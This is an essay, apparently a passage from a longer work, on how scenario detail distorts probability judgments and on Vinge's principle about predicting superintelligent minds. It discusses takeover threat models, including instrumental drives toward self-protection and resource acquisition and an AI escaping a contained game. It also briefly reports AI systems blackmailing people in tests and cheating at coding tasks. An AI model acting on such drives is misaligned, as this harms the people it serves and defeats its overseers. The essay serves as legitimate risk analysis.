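There is even less evidence that scenarios help with AI. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends the method because neither expertise in AI nor forecasting gives reliable predictions. The record of AI forecasts supports this, but scenarios may not do any better. The Government Office for Science says that departments across the British government have used its 2023 scenarios to test policies. This shows that officials find the scenarios useful, but not that the policies improved. A fair test would be to give some departments scenarios and others an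 equally long briefing without them, then compare their plans after several years.

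## What detail does to a scenario's probability

Scenario planners who refuse to state probabilities still have to decide which futures are likely enough to include, and most readers will judge how likely each scenario is anyway. Readers often misjudge this because the details that make a scenario easy to picture also make it less likely to come true as written.

### The conjunction rule

A conjunction is a claim that several things are all true, and it is never more probable than any one of them:

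$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$$

Every way for both A and B to happen is also a way for B to happen, so the rule holds whether or not A and B are related.

To get the probability of a whole story, we multiply the probabilities of its steps, each taken on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened:

$$P(A_1 \text{ and} \dots \text{and } A_n) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_n \mid A_1,\dots,A_{n-1})$$

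Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with a probability of 0.8 given the earlier ones. Each step is likely, but the probability that all ten happen is only 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.11. For the whole scenario to have an even chance, each step would need a probability of about 0.93.

### How people judge conjunctions

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, reported a long series of experiments in which people broke this rule, an error they called the conjunction fallacy. The best known concerns a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations as a student. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be right,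 but 85 percent of the students chose it. They argued that people judge how well a description fits Linda, and "feminist bank teller" fits her better than "bank teller" does.

A scenario usually adds causes, which can also make an event seem more probable. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students about events that might happen in 1983. Half estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2 percent for the flood and 3.1 percent for the earthquake and flood.

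They repeated this in July 1982 with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group gave an average probability of 0.14 percent that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave an average of 0.47 percent, more than three times as high, that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people start with how likely a break would be if there were an invasion, then don't lower the figure enough for the chance that there won't be one.

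No forecaster saw both questions, so none of them contradicted themselves. Someone who had never thought of Poland might reasonably have learned from the question that there was a realistic way for relations to collapse. The two averages can't both be right, but we can't tell from them whether the second group's estimate was too high or the first group's was too low. Comparing the averages directly also understates the inconsistency. If an invasion of Poland would account for only half of all possible ruptures, a rupture of any kind should have been rated twice as probable as one with an invasion, and the ratio between the estimates is off by a factor of nearly seven.

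### Does the result hold up?

The usual objection to the Linda experiment is that the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, or "probable" to mean something like "plausible". Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out in several ways. When they changed the first statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, 57 percent of a new group still rated the conjunction higher. When they asked which statement people would rather bet $10 on, 56 percent chose the conjunction. In a different problem, with die rolls and real money, 65 percent chose a sequence that could come up only if a shorter sequence on offer came up too.

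Expertise in the subject didn't help much. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 physicians to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. On average, 91 percent ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone. Of the 62 who answered a follow-up question, 60 said they had understood that the patient could also have other symptoms.

Statistical training helped when the comparison was obvious. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, only 36 percent committed the fallacy when they rated the two statements about Linda directly. But 85 percent of a group of doctoral students in decision science committed it when the two statements were part of a list of eight. Reading a scenario is much more like the second case, because the reader isn't shown simpler versions of the story to compare it with.

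Other researchers have reproduced the Linda result many times, but its size depends on how they run the experiment. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2010) found that far fewer people made the mistake when a correct answer earned a small payment, and fewer still when they could discuss the problem in pairs or groups of three. Tversky and Kahneman had already found that wording could make a large difference. When they asked what *percentage* of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent of people gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many *out of 100 men*, the share fell to 25 percent, and to 11 percent when people also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

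So people do commit the fallacy, but not inevitably. The evidence about professional forecasters is thinner because it comes from a single congress, though the students' answers followed the same pattern.

### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

A story can affect people's judgment even if they don't misjudge a conjunction. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an event is enough to make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, he had 97 undergraduates imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Earlier researchers had found a similar effect when people explained a hypothetical event, and had attributed it to the causal connections people made. Carroll thought there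 was a simpler explanation, that people judge an event more likely when it comes to mind easily.

W. Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter (1982), in *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance*, found the same for events in people's own lives, such as winning a contest or being arrested. They also tested behaviour by having some householders hear about the benefits of cable television and others imagine themselves enjoying them. About 20 percent of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 47 percent of the second. The experiment shows that imagining something can affect people's behaviour as well as their answers on a questionnaire, though wanting cable television isn't the same as thinking it probable.

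The psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and about the Japanese economy, as the economics blog Econlib (2006) recounts. Before the exercise, the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent. Afterwards they rated every outcome as more likely, including those that didn't happen, and the Canadian probabilities added up to 158 percent on average. Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* mainly argues that open-minded "foxes", who draw on many ideas, predict better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory. But in this exercise foxes who specialised in the topic were the worst affected, because hedgehogs tended to dismiss the odder possibilities.

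The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than the total of 158 percent. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made people take its break-up more seriously would have hurt their scores. But Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point, and if they had voted the other way, the same exercise might have improved those scores. A total of 158 percent is a mistake however events turn out. Dividing every figure by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100 percent, but this would give the right probabilities only if the exercise had inflated all of them by the same factor, and it probably inflated those of vivid outcomes more than those of dull ones.

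Tetlock's research group later ran a large forecasting tournament and taught some of the volunteers to use scenarios, warning them specifically against giving probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent. Training in probabilistic reasoning still improved accuracy more than this scenario training did.

### Yudkowsky on futurists

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, applied these findings to futurism in his essay *Burdensome Details*. He thinks it is too easy to learn the wrong lesson from the Linda problem, which is to avoid the error only when both statements are side by side. The forecasters in Istanbul each saw only one statement, so to avoid the error they would have had to notice the word "and" in it and be alarmed.

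He suggests measuring the "absurdity" of a claim by the logarithm of its probability, so that absurdities can be added. With logarithms to base 2, a claim with a probability of 1/2 has one bit of absurdity and one with a probability of 1/16 has four. If the claims are independent, together they have five bits, or a probability of 1/32. People tend to average the absurdities instead, so a plausible detail makes up for an implausible one.

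Yudkowsky describes a conversation with someone who was enthralled by a futurist's theory that universes replicate through black holes. In this theory, advanced civilisations manufacture the black holes because universes have evolved to make them do it. Yudkowsky pointed out that universes are more likely to replicate *for any reason* than to replicate for this one. The futurist had offered support for replication, and his listener had taken it as support for the whole theory. Similarly, if someone describes a nanotechnological war that begins when China rejects an arms control agreement, Yudkowsky wants to know why it would be China, and evidence that such a war is possible doesn't answer that question.

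In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky makes a related complaint about people who bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* in discussions of AI. They know the films are fiction but may treat them as examples of what happens when someone builds an AI, even though a screenwriter chose the events. People who avoid this mistake may still start from the film's version and adjust too little. Yudkowsky adds that even a careful science-fiction writer can't tell a story as a probability distribution, because the story has to give the hero a particular weapon, not a 30 percent chance of carrying a sword.

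Detail can be good evidence about the person who supplies it. A witness who freely gives times and places is easier to prove wrong, so we have some reason to believe them. If a scenario describes today's chip production correctly, that suggests its author knows the industry, and we may take the author's general claims more seriously. But the detailed version of those claims still can't be more probable than the general one.

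### Unlisted possibilities

Tversky's later work gives some support to the other side. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to *descriptions* of events and not to the events themselves. Each description $A$ has some amount of support $s(A)$, which depends on the evidence that comes to mind. The judged probability that $A$ is true rather than $B$ is

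$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

If $A$ is a general description, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ are separate cases that together cover it, then

$$s(A) \le s(A_1) + s(A_2)$$

A general possibility usually seems less likely than its cases added together, because people don't think of all the cases until someone lists them.

Tversky and Koehler asked students about the causes of death in the United States. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave an average estimate of 58 percent. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates added up to 73 percent. For unnatural causes, the average estimate was 32 percent for the whole category, while the averages for its parts added up to 53 percent.

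In an older experiment, people also underestimated causes that were left off a list. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a list of reasons why a car might fail to start. With a full list, people assigned about 8 percent of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major causes from the list, that share should have risen to about 47 percent, but it rose to only 14 percent.

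Someone judging the chance of a singularity "by any route" may well underestimate it, and may be right to raise the estimate after reading a scenario that describes a route they had overlooked. The forecasters in Istanbul who judged the rupture alone may have made the same mistake, and the scenario may have helped the other group avoid it.

But listing the ways an event could happen can also make people overestimate its probability. In Tversky and Koehler's study, the estimates for natural and unnatural deaths should add up to 100 percent. The general estimates add up to 90 percent and the detailed ones to 126 percent, so people overcorrected, much as Tetlock's experts did. The risk of overestimating is greatest when only one outcome is broken down in detail. A reader who has seen five ways the singularity could happen, but only "it doesn't happen" as the alternative, will probably overestimate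 its probability. The remedy is to give equal detail about the ways it could fail to happen.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but warned that they can make an outcome with one clear path seem more likely than an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways. For example, it is easy to write a scenario in which a careful plan succeeds. The plan may be just as likely to fail, but through many different accidents, each too improbable to get a scenario of its own.

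### Multiplying the stages

Multiplying probabilities can also mislead. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican presidential candidate. With a 50 percent chance at each stage, Trump's overall chance came to about 2 percent. He won the nomination. Yudkowsky later used this as an example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone breaks an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability and arrives at a very low overall probability. One unlikely success doesn't prove an estimate wrong, but this estimate had a serious fault. Surviving the first three stages would have shown that Trump was a much stronger candidate than Silver thought, so his chance at the fourth should have been far above 50 percent.

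The formula for multiplying stages is correct, but it is hard to apply because we have to imagine that all the earlier steps have happened and work out what we would have learned from them. Suppose the first step of a ten-step story has a probability of 0.8. If its success would show that the writer's general picture is right, the remaining nine steps might each have a probability of 0.95. The whole story then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.95<sup>9</sup>, or about 0.50, instead of the 0.11 we would get by giving every step a probability of 0.8.

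Probabilities rise in this way whenever the steps have a common cause. Suppose that building superintelligence is either easy or hard, with equal probability. If it is easy, each of ten steps succeeds with a probability of 0.98, and if it is hard, with a probability of 0.62. Each step taken alone has a probability of 0.8. But the probability that all ten succeed is

$$0.5 \times 0.98^{10} + 0.5 \times 0.62^{10} \approx 0.41$$

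which is nearly four times what we get by multiplying ten figures of 0.8. After one success, the next step has a probability of 0.84, and after nine successes the last step has a probability of 0.97.

The writer also chooses the number of steps. If people give about 0.8 to any step that sounds likely, a story in five steps gets a probability of 0.33 and the same story in twenty steps gets 0.01. To be consistent, someone who gives 0.8 to each of the five would have to give about 0.95 to each of the twenty, and many people are reluctant to use figures so close to 1. A forecaster can check for this inconsistency by dividing the same story in two different ways and comparing the resulting probabilities. Whether every step is necessary matters just as much, as the dispute over the estimate of less than 1 percent for transformative AI by 2043 showed.

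Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's stages can be sound, although some of Yudkowsky's readers have concluded that it is always a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman cite earlier experiments in which people generally gave conjunctions a higher probability than the product of the parts' probabilities. Early success can also make later stages less likely. For example, a laboratory that pulls far ahead of its rivals may alarm a government into stopping it.

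### A scenario as a sample

Many people who write detailed scenarios accept that the exact story has almost no chance of coming true, but don't consider this a flaw. They have a wide range of possible futures in mind, which they find hard to explain in the abstract, so they pick one and tell it from beginning to end. On this reading, a scenario such as *AI 2027* is one sample from a probability distribution.

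Coin tosses show why a sample can be informative even if its own probability is negligible. Any particular sequence of 100 tosses has a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>, but the probability of getting some sequence with between 40 and 60 heads is about 96 percent. Someone who had never seen a coin tossed would learn something from one such sequence, even though that exact sequence will almost certainly never come up again, because it represents a class of sequences that is very probable.

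Unlike a coin sequence, which belongs to an obvious class, a story about the future belongs to many. The same scenario could represent all the futures in which AI progresses quickly, or only those in which AI takes control of the world within three years. A writer who doesn't say which can persuade readers with the narrow version and defend only the broad one when challenged. It would help if writers named the class in advance and gave it a probability.

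The sample also has to be fair. Most writers choose what seems the most likely development at each step, because anything else looks arbitrary. If each of ten steps independently has an 80 percent chance of going as expected, the story in which all ten do is the most likely single story, but its probability is only 11 percent. The most likely number of surprises is two, so a story with none is atypical. A writer who chose each step at random, according to its probability, would usually get a less tidy story that gave a better idea of what to expect. A single story, even a fairly sampled one, can't show how widely the possible futures differ, so the writer needs several.

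### Finding the claims that matter

To judge how seriously to take a detailed story, a reader can reduce it to the few claims its conclusion depends on. The reason, given in the AI Alignment Forum's entry on *burdensome details*, is that we need evidence for any detail we assert but can sum over the details we make no claim about. If it makes no difference whether the first superintelligence appears in March or October, the probability of the claim includes both cases.

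Vinge's 1998 story about a race between two nation states, with its military programs and spies, is a good example. Suppose we care about the conclusion that whoever builds the first superhuman intellect will take very large risks to do it. We can test whether a detail matters by changing it and checking whether the conclusion still follows. It would still follow if the rivals were companies instead of states and there were no spying, but not if one side were ten years ahead or if neither thought that being first was decisive.

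That leaves three claims. Suppose someone does build such an intellect and, to use invented numbers, the probability that two rivals are close together is 0.7. If they are, the probability that both think being first is decisive is 0.6, and if both of these hold, the probability that they take very large risks is 0.7. The probability that all three claims are true is then 0.29. If the rivals also have to be states with military programs (0.2) and spying has to speed up the race (0.5), the probability falls to 0.03. But a single careless builder might take very large risks without any race. If the chance of that is 0.2 whenever the race in the three claims doesn't happen, the total probability that someone takes very large risks is 0.44.

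| What one is betting on | Probability |
|---|---|
| Vinge's story, with states, armies and spies | 0.03 |
| Any race that leads to very large risks | 0.29 |
| Very large risks for any reason | 0.44 |

It is a mistake to dismiss the conclusion because the story has a probability of 0.03. It is also a mistake to expect a race between armies because the story is convincing. Which details matter also depends on the scenario's purpose. For example, an official deciding how much to spend on protecting laboratories from spies needs a scenario that includes spying.

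The invented numbers could easily be wrong, but they are much easier to dispute than a general impression of the story. It also helps to ask in how many of 100 possible futures a race would lead to very large risks, and in how many it wouldn't. If the two answers add up to more than 100, at least one is too high. This phrasing worked best in Tversky and Kahneman's heart attack survey.

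## Predicting a mind smarter than one's own

In Vinge's story, two governments race to build a superhuman intellect, and we have some idea how governments behave. The story stops just before the intellect starts to act. Vinge had run into trouble at that same point much earlier, as a young fiction writer.

Vinge's early story "Bookworm, Run!" is about a chimpanzee whose mind people have amplified with a computer. He never wrote the important sequel, about the first amplified human. When he once tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge had extrapolated technology straightforwardly and ended up with a character whose thoughts he wasn't clever enough to invent.

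In his 1993 essay, Vinge presented this as a problem for every writer of hard science fiction, which tries to stay close to known science. These writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their most extravagant ideas millions of years ahead, but now even careful extrapolation of the near future seemed to lead to something unknowable.

A novelist's difficulty is poor evidence about the world, since novelists fail for many reasons. But the argument behind this particular difficulty doesn't depend on fiction.

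### Vinge's principle

The argument is easiest to state for chess:

1. Anyone who could predict every move a better player would make, in any position, could play as well as that player by making the predicted moves.
2. We can't play as well as that player.
3. Therefore we can't predict every move that player would make.

This argument resembles Popper's argument about future knowledge, because in both cases predicting the thing would amount to already having it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article from an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI safety, extends the conclusion to any domain too complicated for perfect play. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's programmers were much weaker players than Kasparov, so to build a machine that could beat him, they had to give up the ability to predict where it would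 move.

The argument is valid, but it shows only that we will fail to predict some of the better player's moves, not how many. I could predict nine out of ten of Deep Blue's moves and still lose every game, because one bad move is often enough to lose. Some moves are also easy for anyone to predict, such as when a king is in check and has only one square to go to.

A reader of the Arbital article raised another difficulty by asking whether we could find Deep Blue's exact move by working through all its computations on paper. In principle we could, which is why the article refers to prediction without machine aid. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, so a person examining one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. The reader also asked whether such a machine is more intelligent than we are or only faster. If it is only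 faster, it has what Vinge called weak superhumanity, and the principle holds only because we don't have enough time to do the computations ourselves.

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy presents the argument as a formal impossibility result. He defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be equally smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

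This is the chess argument with a superintelligence in place of the chess player, and it has the same limits. One could predict many of a superintelligence's decisions without contradiction, and Yampolskiy acknowledges that his result allows for statistical forecasts that do better than chance. He also cites Rice's theorem, which shows that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program will behave in some specified way. But the theorem applies to unintelligent programs as well as intelligent ones, and it doesn't rule out proving something about a particular program. It therefore adds little to the case that *intelligence* makes a system hard to predict.

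### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

We may be able to predict how a game will end even if we can't predict a player's moves, as an imaginary player called RandomBlue shows.

White has 20 legal first moves in chess. Someone who knows the rules but no strategy might give each of them a probability of 5 percent. This forecast is perfectly calibrated whoever is playing, since exactly one of the 20 moves will happen. Suppose this person also gives probabilities for the chess computer Deep Blue's move in every later position, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks each move at random according to those probabilities. The forecast of the next move is then the same for both players, but any sensible person would expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a good chance against RandomBlue.

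A simpler game shows how both beliefs can be reasonable. A building has ten rooms in a row, each with 20 doors. Only one door in each room leads onward, and you don't know which. You watch a guide who has memorised the way and a stranger who chooses doors at random. For both, you give each door a 5 percent chance of being chosen. But the guide will certainly get through, while the stranger's chance is 1 in 20<sup>10</sup>, or about one in ten trillion. The 5 percent forecasts don't reflect that the guide will choose door 7, for example, only if it is the right one.

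Which door leads onward depends on facts about the building that you haven't seen, whereas which moves win in chess follows from rules you already know. An ideal reasoner who could trace every possible game would have no reason to treat the two players differently, because the rules and the probabilities of the moves would fix the probability of each result. People can't do this. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares explain this in a note to *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The rules of chess determine a vast structure of possible games that no player knows completely, not even the best chess program. A stronger player knows more of it than we do, so our belief about the result can contain information that our forecasts of the moves do not.

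Vingean uncertainty means being unsure of a smarter agent's moves while being more confident of the result. It changes what I should learn from a surprising move. If RandomBlue makes a move I thought was terrible, I expect to win sooner, but if Deep Blue makes the same move, I should suspect that I misjudged it and that my position is worse than I believed.

To be confident that Deep Blue will win, we therefore need evidence other than its moves. Its record against other players is one kind. Its programmers also knew what it was searching for, because they had designed it to compare moves by how good the resulting positions were for it. Without either kind of evidence, we can't tell whether a player whose moves baffle us is brilliant or is choosing moves at random, like RandomBlue.

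### Where the principle applies

In a simple enough game, cleverness can't make a player unpredictable. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, because that person can play perfectly too. But he warns that every game and every computer is part of a much more complicated world. If a machine playing the game could use its own circuits as a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent, knowing all about tic-tac-toe would no longer be enough.

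In a rich domain, we may fail to recognise a winning strategy even when we see it. Yudkowsky imagines someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house and would understand a plan to run cold river water over the walls. But they wouldn't understand a sketch of an air conditioner, because they wouldn't know the physical facts that make it work. They also couldn't have listed it beforehand as a possible cooling method, even one with a low probability.

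To predict what a smarter mind will achieve, knowing its aim matters as much as knowing its domain. We can predict that Deep Blue will win because its programmers built it to win. An equally skilled program built to lose would lose just as reliably. If we didn't know which program was playing, we could predict very little about the result from its skill.

The agent must also be competent at the task in question. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows a position where White has extra pieces that can't achieve anything, and a human player can see that the game is a draw. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than Deep Blue, relies heavily on deep search and rates the position as winning for White. So a player can be much better than we are overall and still be worse in some positions, and in those positions we may predict the result better than it does.

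Surprising behaviour doesn't prove superior ability. Yudkowsky notes that an AI less competent than a person overall may still surprise us because it searches through options that people find hard to think about. He thinks this explains most anecdotes about AI systems doing surprising things.

### The dispute of 1998

Vinge's principle is much weaker than the claim that an opaque wall lies across the future. Most of the commentators whose views Hanson collected in 1998 attacked that stronger claim. This struck Vinge, because in his earlier conversations people had usually doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human. Hanson's commentators mostly accepted that this was possible but doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

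Hanson's case was the most developed. Vinge had compared our position after the singularity to that of a goldfish among humans. Hanson replied that this assumes no mind can understand one more than slightly smarter than itself. He thought the important difference was whether a mind can think abstractly. A goldfish doesn't understand us because it doesn't understand anything abstractly, whereas even a stupid computer program can represent almost anything we explain to it in enough detail. Humans have general language, and have already learned a good deal about possible minds from computer science, neuroscience and the study of animals. Understanding new minds may require concepts we don't have yet, but he saw little reason to think we couldn't learn those concepts from others or develop them ourselves.

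He also pointed out that groups of people already understand and manage systems too complex for any one member, so humanity isn't limited to what one person can hold in mind. He thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than ending at a sharp horizon. He also thought that calling the future after the singularity "unknowable" did real harm, because it gave clever people a reason to stop thinking about it.

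Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. I think Hanson was right about what we could understand, but that this settles less than he hoped about what we can foresee. People who have to plan ahead can't use an explanation that comes afterwards. The person in the eleventh century could have learned how an air conditioner works from a patient teacher, but couldn't have predicted it. Deep Blue's programmers understood its method but couldn't say where it would move.

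Bostrom objected that if we believed nobody *can* know anything about the world after the singularity, we would have no reason to try to bring the singularity about in a good way, because we couldn't anticipate the effect of anything we did. That claim is much stronger than the claim that we know little about that world now. It could still be true, since the world might really be that hopeless, but nobody can consistently hold it while recommending precautions. Vinge came close to doing so when he said that if the transition is slow, speculating about what superhumans might be like is "a matter of life and death".

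Bostrom also offered some grounds for prediction. He expected economic rationality to make some behaviour predictable if several independent superintelligences competed, although he suspected there might be only one. He also expected the final state of the world to depend on the values of the first superintelligence, which people could influence. He found it plausible that a superintelligence could want to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, except that it was hard to see why anyone would build one. But he accepted that knowing a superintelligence's values might not tell us much. We might know that it wanted to maximise pleasure without being able to work out what physical arrangement would do that, or imagine what it would be like to live in it.

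Each of these grounds depends on an assumption about the minds involved. Hanson had already met this objection in July 1998, when he submitted a paper as an example of mathematical predictions about life after the singularity. In a message headed *Re: The Singularity*, a correspondent praised the paper's reasoning but said it rested on reasonable though unsupported assumptions, mainly that a superintelligence would want to expand and that there would be more than one.

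Vinge's picture of the posthuman world shows how such assumptions could fail. In a short 1996 piece attached to his replies, he imagined a worldwide network of billions of reasoning nodes. They merge into very large minds to work on a hard problem and then break up, sometimes into minds of human size. The losers of a competition go on contributing to the winner, much as bacteria pass on useful genes. Economists normally start with what each agent wants and owns, but this world might have no lasting agents.

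The physicist Michael Nielsen, whose comment Yampolskiy also discusses, argued more cautiously that a future is predictable to some extent whenever we have reason not to give every possibility the same probability, and that we can at least rule some possibilities out. In 1982, for example, two groups of researchers worked out, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies unknown quantum states. So we can discover new limits on every future technology, including a superintelligence's, without discovering any new physics. Vinge had once suggested that any goal a human could state and measure might be attainable after the singularity, but he conceded that Nielsen had found clear goals that weren't.

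### Insects and stock markets

Hanson continued the debate on a mailing list, and Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) is a selection of the posts. In the first, the programmer Hal Finney looked more closely at the comparison between humans and insects, which others had used to make posthumans seem unknowable. He argued that it is unfair to ask whether an insect understands us, because it doesn't understand anything in our sense. We should instead ask whether the simple model of the world built into its instincts works when it meets humans, and often it does. Butterflies avoid large animals, which protects them from people with nets. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off us very successfully. Finney concluded that we might likewise predict some simple things about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

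This is a good reply to the claim that we can know nothing, but the comparison isn't entirely reassuring. The cockroach's instincts evolved over a very long time, and we notice the species that cope with us more readily than those we have wiped out. Instincts can also fail when people change the surroundings. A moth circles a street lamp because it follows a rule that worked well enough before street lamps existed. Our own simple predictions could fail in the same way, perhaps without warning.

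The computer scientist Nick Szabo wrote that if a singularity is a point beyond which we can't predict, then the stock market is a rolling singularity, and so is most of the weather. People have always been bad at predicting the future, so he didn't see what was new. One reader answered that we can predict a great deal about both. Stocks tend to rise over the long run, and forecasts of global warming differ by only a few degrees. The reader added that after a singularity, we might not even know whether there would be any humans.

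The reader is right that the difference of degree is large. But Szabo's example shows that Vinge's principle describes something familiar. If I could reliably predict tomorrow's share prices from public information, I could make a fortune, and other traders would soon copy me until the opportunity had gone. We can't predict the prices, partly because so many clever people are trying to, but we don't regard the economy as unknowable.

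By the middle of September 1998, Vinge had retreated to his milder claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". He still enjoyed speculating further, usually after saying he had no business doing so. Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle". He complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans, and was unwilling to defend his views on how soon and how fast.

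Hanson's frustration is understandable, since hardly anyone would deny the milder claim. But Vinge hadn't quite abandoned the stronger one. Three days later he rejected a proposal to speak of a "horizon" instead of a singularity, a term that suggests we will simply see further as we advance. Vinge expected a change more like an embryo becoming a child, which we would hardly describe as the embryo moving along to better things.

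### The endpoint and the path

Yudkowsky and Soares use Vingean uncertainty to support a much bolder prediction than any made in the 1998 debate. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods. They tell a story about how this might happen, but don't claim to know the actual steps. On the book's website they compare the situation to a chess game against Stockfish 17. We can easily predict that Stockfish will win, though not which moves it will make. They think that as an AI gets smarter, its actions in the real world likewise become harder to predict, while it becomes easier to predict that it will reach "whatever destination" it is steering towards.

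The part about chess is hard to dispute. Under the Elo rating system, the expected score of a player whose rating is $d$ points below the opponent's is

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. An estimate for Stockfish 14, an older version, puts it at 3549. Magnus Carlsen, the best human player, has had a rating of 2853. The difference of 696 points gives him an expected score of about 0.018, or fewer than two points from a hundred games. The formula is crude for gaps this large, but nobody would bet on Carlsen.

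In chemistry, it is often easy to predict the stable state in which a reaction will end, but very hard even to observe the unstable states on the way there. Chemists have good theoretical and experimental reasons to expect that particular stable state. Anyone who claims that the endpoint of AI development is easier to predict than the path also needs to give a reason that applies to AI.

The difficulty with "whatever destination", as Yudkowsky and Soares themselves insist, is that we don't know the destination. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another page on their site, explains that all good methods of prediction end up giving similar answers. A system trained to predict the view from a window will expect blue, grey or dark skies, never plaid ones, whatever technology its makers use. But two equally skilful systems can steer towards different places, and Yudkowsky and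 Soares believe that the preferences of a mature AI will be "practically impossible to predict".

So their forecast can't rest on knowing the AI's aim. It has to rest on the claim that nearly every aim it might have would lead to the same endpoint. If $g$ stands for a possible aim, the probability of disaster is

$$P(\text{disaster}) = \sum_g P(g)\,P(\text{disaster} \mid g)$$

This can be high even if we don't know $g$, provided that almost all the probability falls on aims that lead to disaster. Omohundro tries to show that it does by arguing that almost any capable AI would protect itself and acquire resources. Yampolskiy accepts this argument and holds that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same intermediate goals. If he is right, we can also predict something about the path, because we would expect an AI to gather energy and computing power even if we didn't know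 what it would use them for.

Counting the possible aims isn't enough, though, because training makes some aims more likely than others. The probability of disaster depends on how strongly training favours aims that people could live with. Suppose 99 of 100 possible aims would be disastrous. If all the aims are equally likely, the probability of disaster is 99 percent. If training makes the one harmless aim 200 times as likely as each of the others, the probability falls to about 33 percent.

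The book's critics have concentrated on this point. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a model's behaviour follows closely from its training. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and have an obvious interest in the question. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which produced humans who like ice cream, an outcome that would have been hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution can only adjust the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison, since a person who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

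Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because many different aims could make an AI act friendly during training. If every candidate aim would produce the same behaviour, observing it shouldn't change our estimate of which aim the AI has. Barnett and colleagues answer that a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might also be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody takes that idea seriously without specific evidence. However, we dismiss the plot because we have known many people who brought cookies, and nobody has comparable experience of superintelligences. Barnett and colleagues would say that we do have experience of millions of conversations with present systems. The disagreement is then about how much those systems resemble their successors.

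The two sides even interpret the same incidents in opposite ways. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which AI systems blackmailed people in tests, cheated at coding tasks or praised Hitler, and take them as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues point out that people do all these things, and that the systems learned from human writing. I think whether the drives are alien or human-like matters less to the forecast than both sides suggest because, as one reader of the critique remarked, a single human who became superintelligent might also be a disaster for everyone else.

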